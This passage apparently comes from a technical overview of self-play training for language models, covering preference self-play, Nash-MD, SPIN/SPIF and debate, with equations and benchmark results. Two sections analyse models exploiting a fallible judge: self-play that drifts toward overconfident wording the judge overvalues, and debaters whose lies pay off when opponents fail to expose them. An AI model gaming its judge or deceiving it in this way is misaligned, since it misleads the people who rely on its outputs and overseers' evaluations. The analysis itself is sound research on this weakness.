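Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, η is the step size, and P(y ≻ π_t | x) is how often y beats the current model's answers. Answers that win more often become more likely. In the worked example, the model starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C. A wins 60% of the time, C 50% and B 40%, so with η = 1 the new probabilities are about 37% for A, 33% for C and 30% for B.

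Researchers who train two players against each other normally have to store and update both. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough, because if both players start from the same policy and use the same update rule, the symmetry of the game gives them the same feedback in every round, so they stay identical.

The average policy therefore approaches equilibrium under any learning rule with vanishing regret, just as it does with two players. For the rule above, Wu and colleagues prove that the gap from equilibrium shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds. Swamy and colleagues obtain a faster rate, roughly 1/T, when one answer clearly beats all the others.

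The latest policy has no such guarantee, and in the worked example it moves away from equilibrium in every round. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy changes by

log Σ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) − η/2

The model wins half its contests against itself, so the average of P(y ≻ π_t) over its own answers is one-half. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so this expression can't be negative. It is zero only when all the model's answers win equally often. The first round raises the divergence from 0.231 to 0.234, and later rounds raise it further.

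Swamy and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated four-legged robot. They set up the preferences so that each finishing direction lost to the next one around a circle. Over all of training, the robot covered the directions fairly evenly, as the equilibrium requires, but it did so by cycling through them, favoring a different one at each stage. Their other experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. When they added random errors to the judge's choices, self-play did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks, probably because fitting a reward model averages out the errors.

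Wu and colleagues did train language models. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compares them. Training then minimizes the average of

[log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η · (P̂(y) − ½)]²

where P̂(y) is the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. With η = 1, an answer that wins 70% of the time should become e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as likely. One that wins 30% should become about 0.82 times as likely. Direct Preference Optimization, by contrast, can widen the gap between a winning and a losing answer by making the loser less likely without making the winner more likely.

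The method used 60,000 prompts and no answers from a stronger model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an automatic judge, Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo after correcting for answer length, and Llama-3-8B reached 38.8%. Wu and colleagues report gains of more than 11 percentage points over the starting models. These are good results for training with such a small judge, but win rates against a fixed opponent don't show that either model came close to equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show it either, because the method keeps only the latest policy.

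### A guarantee for the last policy

Munos and colleagues prove a result for the last policy by changing both the game and the opponent. Each player now pays a KL penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy μ. The model also plays against a blend of itself and the reference:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t^μ))

The method is called Nash-MD, for "mirror descent". With step sizes that shrink at the right rate, the KL divergence from the equilibrium of the penalized game to the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 would take about 80,000 updates. Training may need far fewer, because this is only an upper bound. The proof covers only the tabular case, not language models.

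The penalty also moves the equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, the same kind that a fixed magnet produces. In the worked example, with τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the model settles on about 39% A, 13% B and 48% C. A rival that always answered C would win about 53% of the time, which is a modest weakness and much smaller than that of a model that always answers A.

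Munos and colleagues tested a practical version on summarization. Their best model trained against an opponent that was mostly the current model, with a weight of 12.5% on the reference model. PaLM 2 picked this model's summaries over those of a model trained by plain self-play 59% of the time, and over those of a model trained by ordinary preference training 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with ordinary preference training isn't entirely fair, because the two methods learned from different judges.

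They also trained a model against only the starting model, which stayed fixed. PaLM 2 preferred this model's summaries to the starting model's 94% of the time, but it preferred the self-play model's summaries to the starting model's 98% of the time. When the two trained models were compared directly, PaLM 2 preferred the self-play model's summaries 79% of the time. A best response should do better than any other policy against the opponent it trained on. The model trained against the fixed opponent did worse against that opponent than the self-play model did, so either training had failed to find the best response or PaLM 2's preferences differed from those of the judge used in training.

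Researchers also claim that the last policy converges in other methods. According to Munos and colleagues, a 2024 method called MTPO converges to the same kind of penalized equilibrium, but its speed depends on the probability of the reference policy's least likely answer, which is extremely small for whole paragraphs of text. *S-SPPO* (2026) cites another method, Magnetic Preference Optimization, whose paper claims last-iterate convergence for language-model alignment in its title. A guarantee about equilibrium covers only how well a model does according to a particular judge.

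### Both copies can learn to fool the judge

Suppose the judge overvalues confident wording, like the reward model in the earlier example, and prefers confident answers to better, careful ones 57% of the time. The equilibrium is then to always answer confidently, so the model would be overconfident more often as self-play approached equilibrium. Like the customers in El and Zou's sales contest, the judge can be fooled and can't learn from it.

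Preference self-play therefore addresses a different problem than adversarial games might. It can handle preferences that no consistent set of scores can describe, but it doesn't make the judge harder to fool.

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model needs less updating than a reward model as the language model changes. The best-fitting reward scores depend on which answers people compared. In the worked example, balanced comparisons give A the highest score. If the comparisons came from a model playing the equilibrium mixture, every answer would win half the time, and the best fit would give all three the same score. The probability that people prefer A to B is 90% in both cases. With limited data, however, a preference model can be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

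### Learning to sound like the training data

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, use self-play without a separate judge. Their method, SPIN, starts with a set of prompts and good answers. A frozen copy of the model writes its own answer to each prompt, and the model in training learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart. It does so by minimizing

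L = E[ log(1 + e^(−d)) ]

d = λ · log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − λ · log(π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x))

where y is the answer from the data, y′ is the frozen copy's answer, and λ controls the size of the step. At first π and π_t are identical, so d is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes y twice as likely and y′ half as likely, with λ = 1, d becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22. The improved model then becomes the new frozen copy.

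In one example, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The answer in the data says that current figures aren't available but that buses have historically been the most popular. The model's answer at first states that 55% of commuters drive and gives exact figures for other kinds of transport. After one round of SPIN, its answer no longer includes percentages. The training made the answer more cautious only because the answer in the data was cautious.

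Training stops when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the data, because the two can no longer be told apart and no change can lower the average loss. Chen and colleagues prove this and acknowledge that it also limits what the model can learn. They describe the target answers as human, but their experiments use dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. As with SPAG's imitation stage, some of the improvement comes from copying a stronger model.

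Over four rounds, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. Training the model longer to imitate the same data added less than 1 point. Scores rose most in the first round, by more than 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by more than 5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, describe SPIN as a contest between a language model and a reward player:

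max_r min_π E_data[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r)

The reward player r maximizes the gap between its scores for answers from the data and its scores for the model's answers, and the model π minimizes that gap. The term ψ(r) regularizes the reward. Robotics researchers have long used this approach, *adversarial imitation learning*, to train machines to copy an expert's behavior. In SPIN, one network plays both parts, because the reward is the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since the last round. Li and colleagues show that Wu and colleagues' method fits the same framework, with the judge's preferred answers in place of the expert's.

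They prove that the gap from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, but only for the average policy. They leave the convergence of the last model, which they note is the one developers use, to future work. The theorem also requires bounded rewards and a simpler loss than the one above, so it doesn't directly cover standard SPIN, whose rewards can grow without limit.

Li and colleagues' version, SPIF, keeps the rewards within bounds. They compared it with SPIN and ordinary imitation, averaging results over five training runs. The table shows mean scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

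| Model | Before training | Ordinary imitation | SPIN, three rounds | SPIF, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

On these tests, SPIN did no better than ordinary imitation on the smallest model and only slightly better on the other two. The four benchmarks don't include GSM8K or TruthfulQA, where Chen and colleagues found the largest early gains, so the results don't contradict theirs. But they suggest that SPIN's benefit is narrower than the original average implies. SPIF's advantage of 0.7 to 1.8 points over ordinary imitation is more consistent, though Li and colleagues were testing their own method.

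### Debate in front of a judge

Debate training combines an opponent that learns with a judge who can be persuaded. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and the judge chooses between them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when models trained this way. Judge accuracy is a more useful measure than a debater's win rate, since two equally matched debaters would each win half the time even if the judge were always wrong.

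In ordinary preference self-play, neither copy responds to what the other wrote. A debater can tell the judge that its opponent's evidence is false. Suppose a lie wins 70% of debates if nobody challenges it but only 35% if the opponent exposes it, while an honest argument wins 50%. If the opponent exposes a fraction e of lies, lying wins

0.70 − 0.35e

of the time. Lying stops paying once the opponent exposes more than about 57% of lies. As the opponent learns to do this, it protects the judge even though the judge hasn't changed.

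The protection depends on whether the judge can follow the challenge. If a debater whose lie is exposed still wins 55% of the time, perhaps because the rebuttal is too technical, lying remains a winning strategy however good the opponent becomes. Both debaters could also adopt a misleading style that the judge likes, as long as criticizing it doesn't help either of them win. The encouraging result for judge accuracy may therefore not hold for harder questions or weaker judges.

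Debate would come between the last two rows of the table below. A debater can expose an opponent's deception, as in a game, but the result still depends on a judge's opinion.

| Set-up | Who or what decides the result | What adapts | What the model can exploit | What theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model | A model fitted to people's earlier choices | The language model | Errors in the reward model, including ones it shares with raters | A best policy for the given reward and KL penalty, if optimization succeeds |
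| Game against a fixed opponent | The rules | The learner | The opponent's habits and loopholes in the rules | A best response to that opponent, if optimization succeeds, which others may be able to exploit |
| Preference self-play | A judge, usually a fixed preference model | The model and its copy | The judge's errors | The average policy approaches equilibrium; with Nash-MD, the last policy approaches the equilibrium of a penalized game. Both results assume idealized updates |
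| Game self-play | The rules | The model and its copy | Loopholes in the rules and weaknesses that the copies share | For zero-sum games, the average policy approaches equilibrium under suitable learning rules, and the last policy does under some regularized ones. Neither result covers SPAG or SPIRAL as trained |
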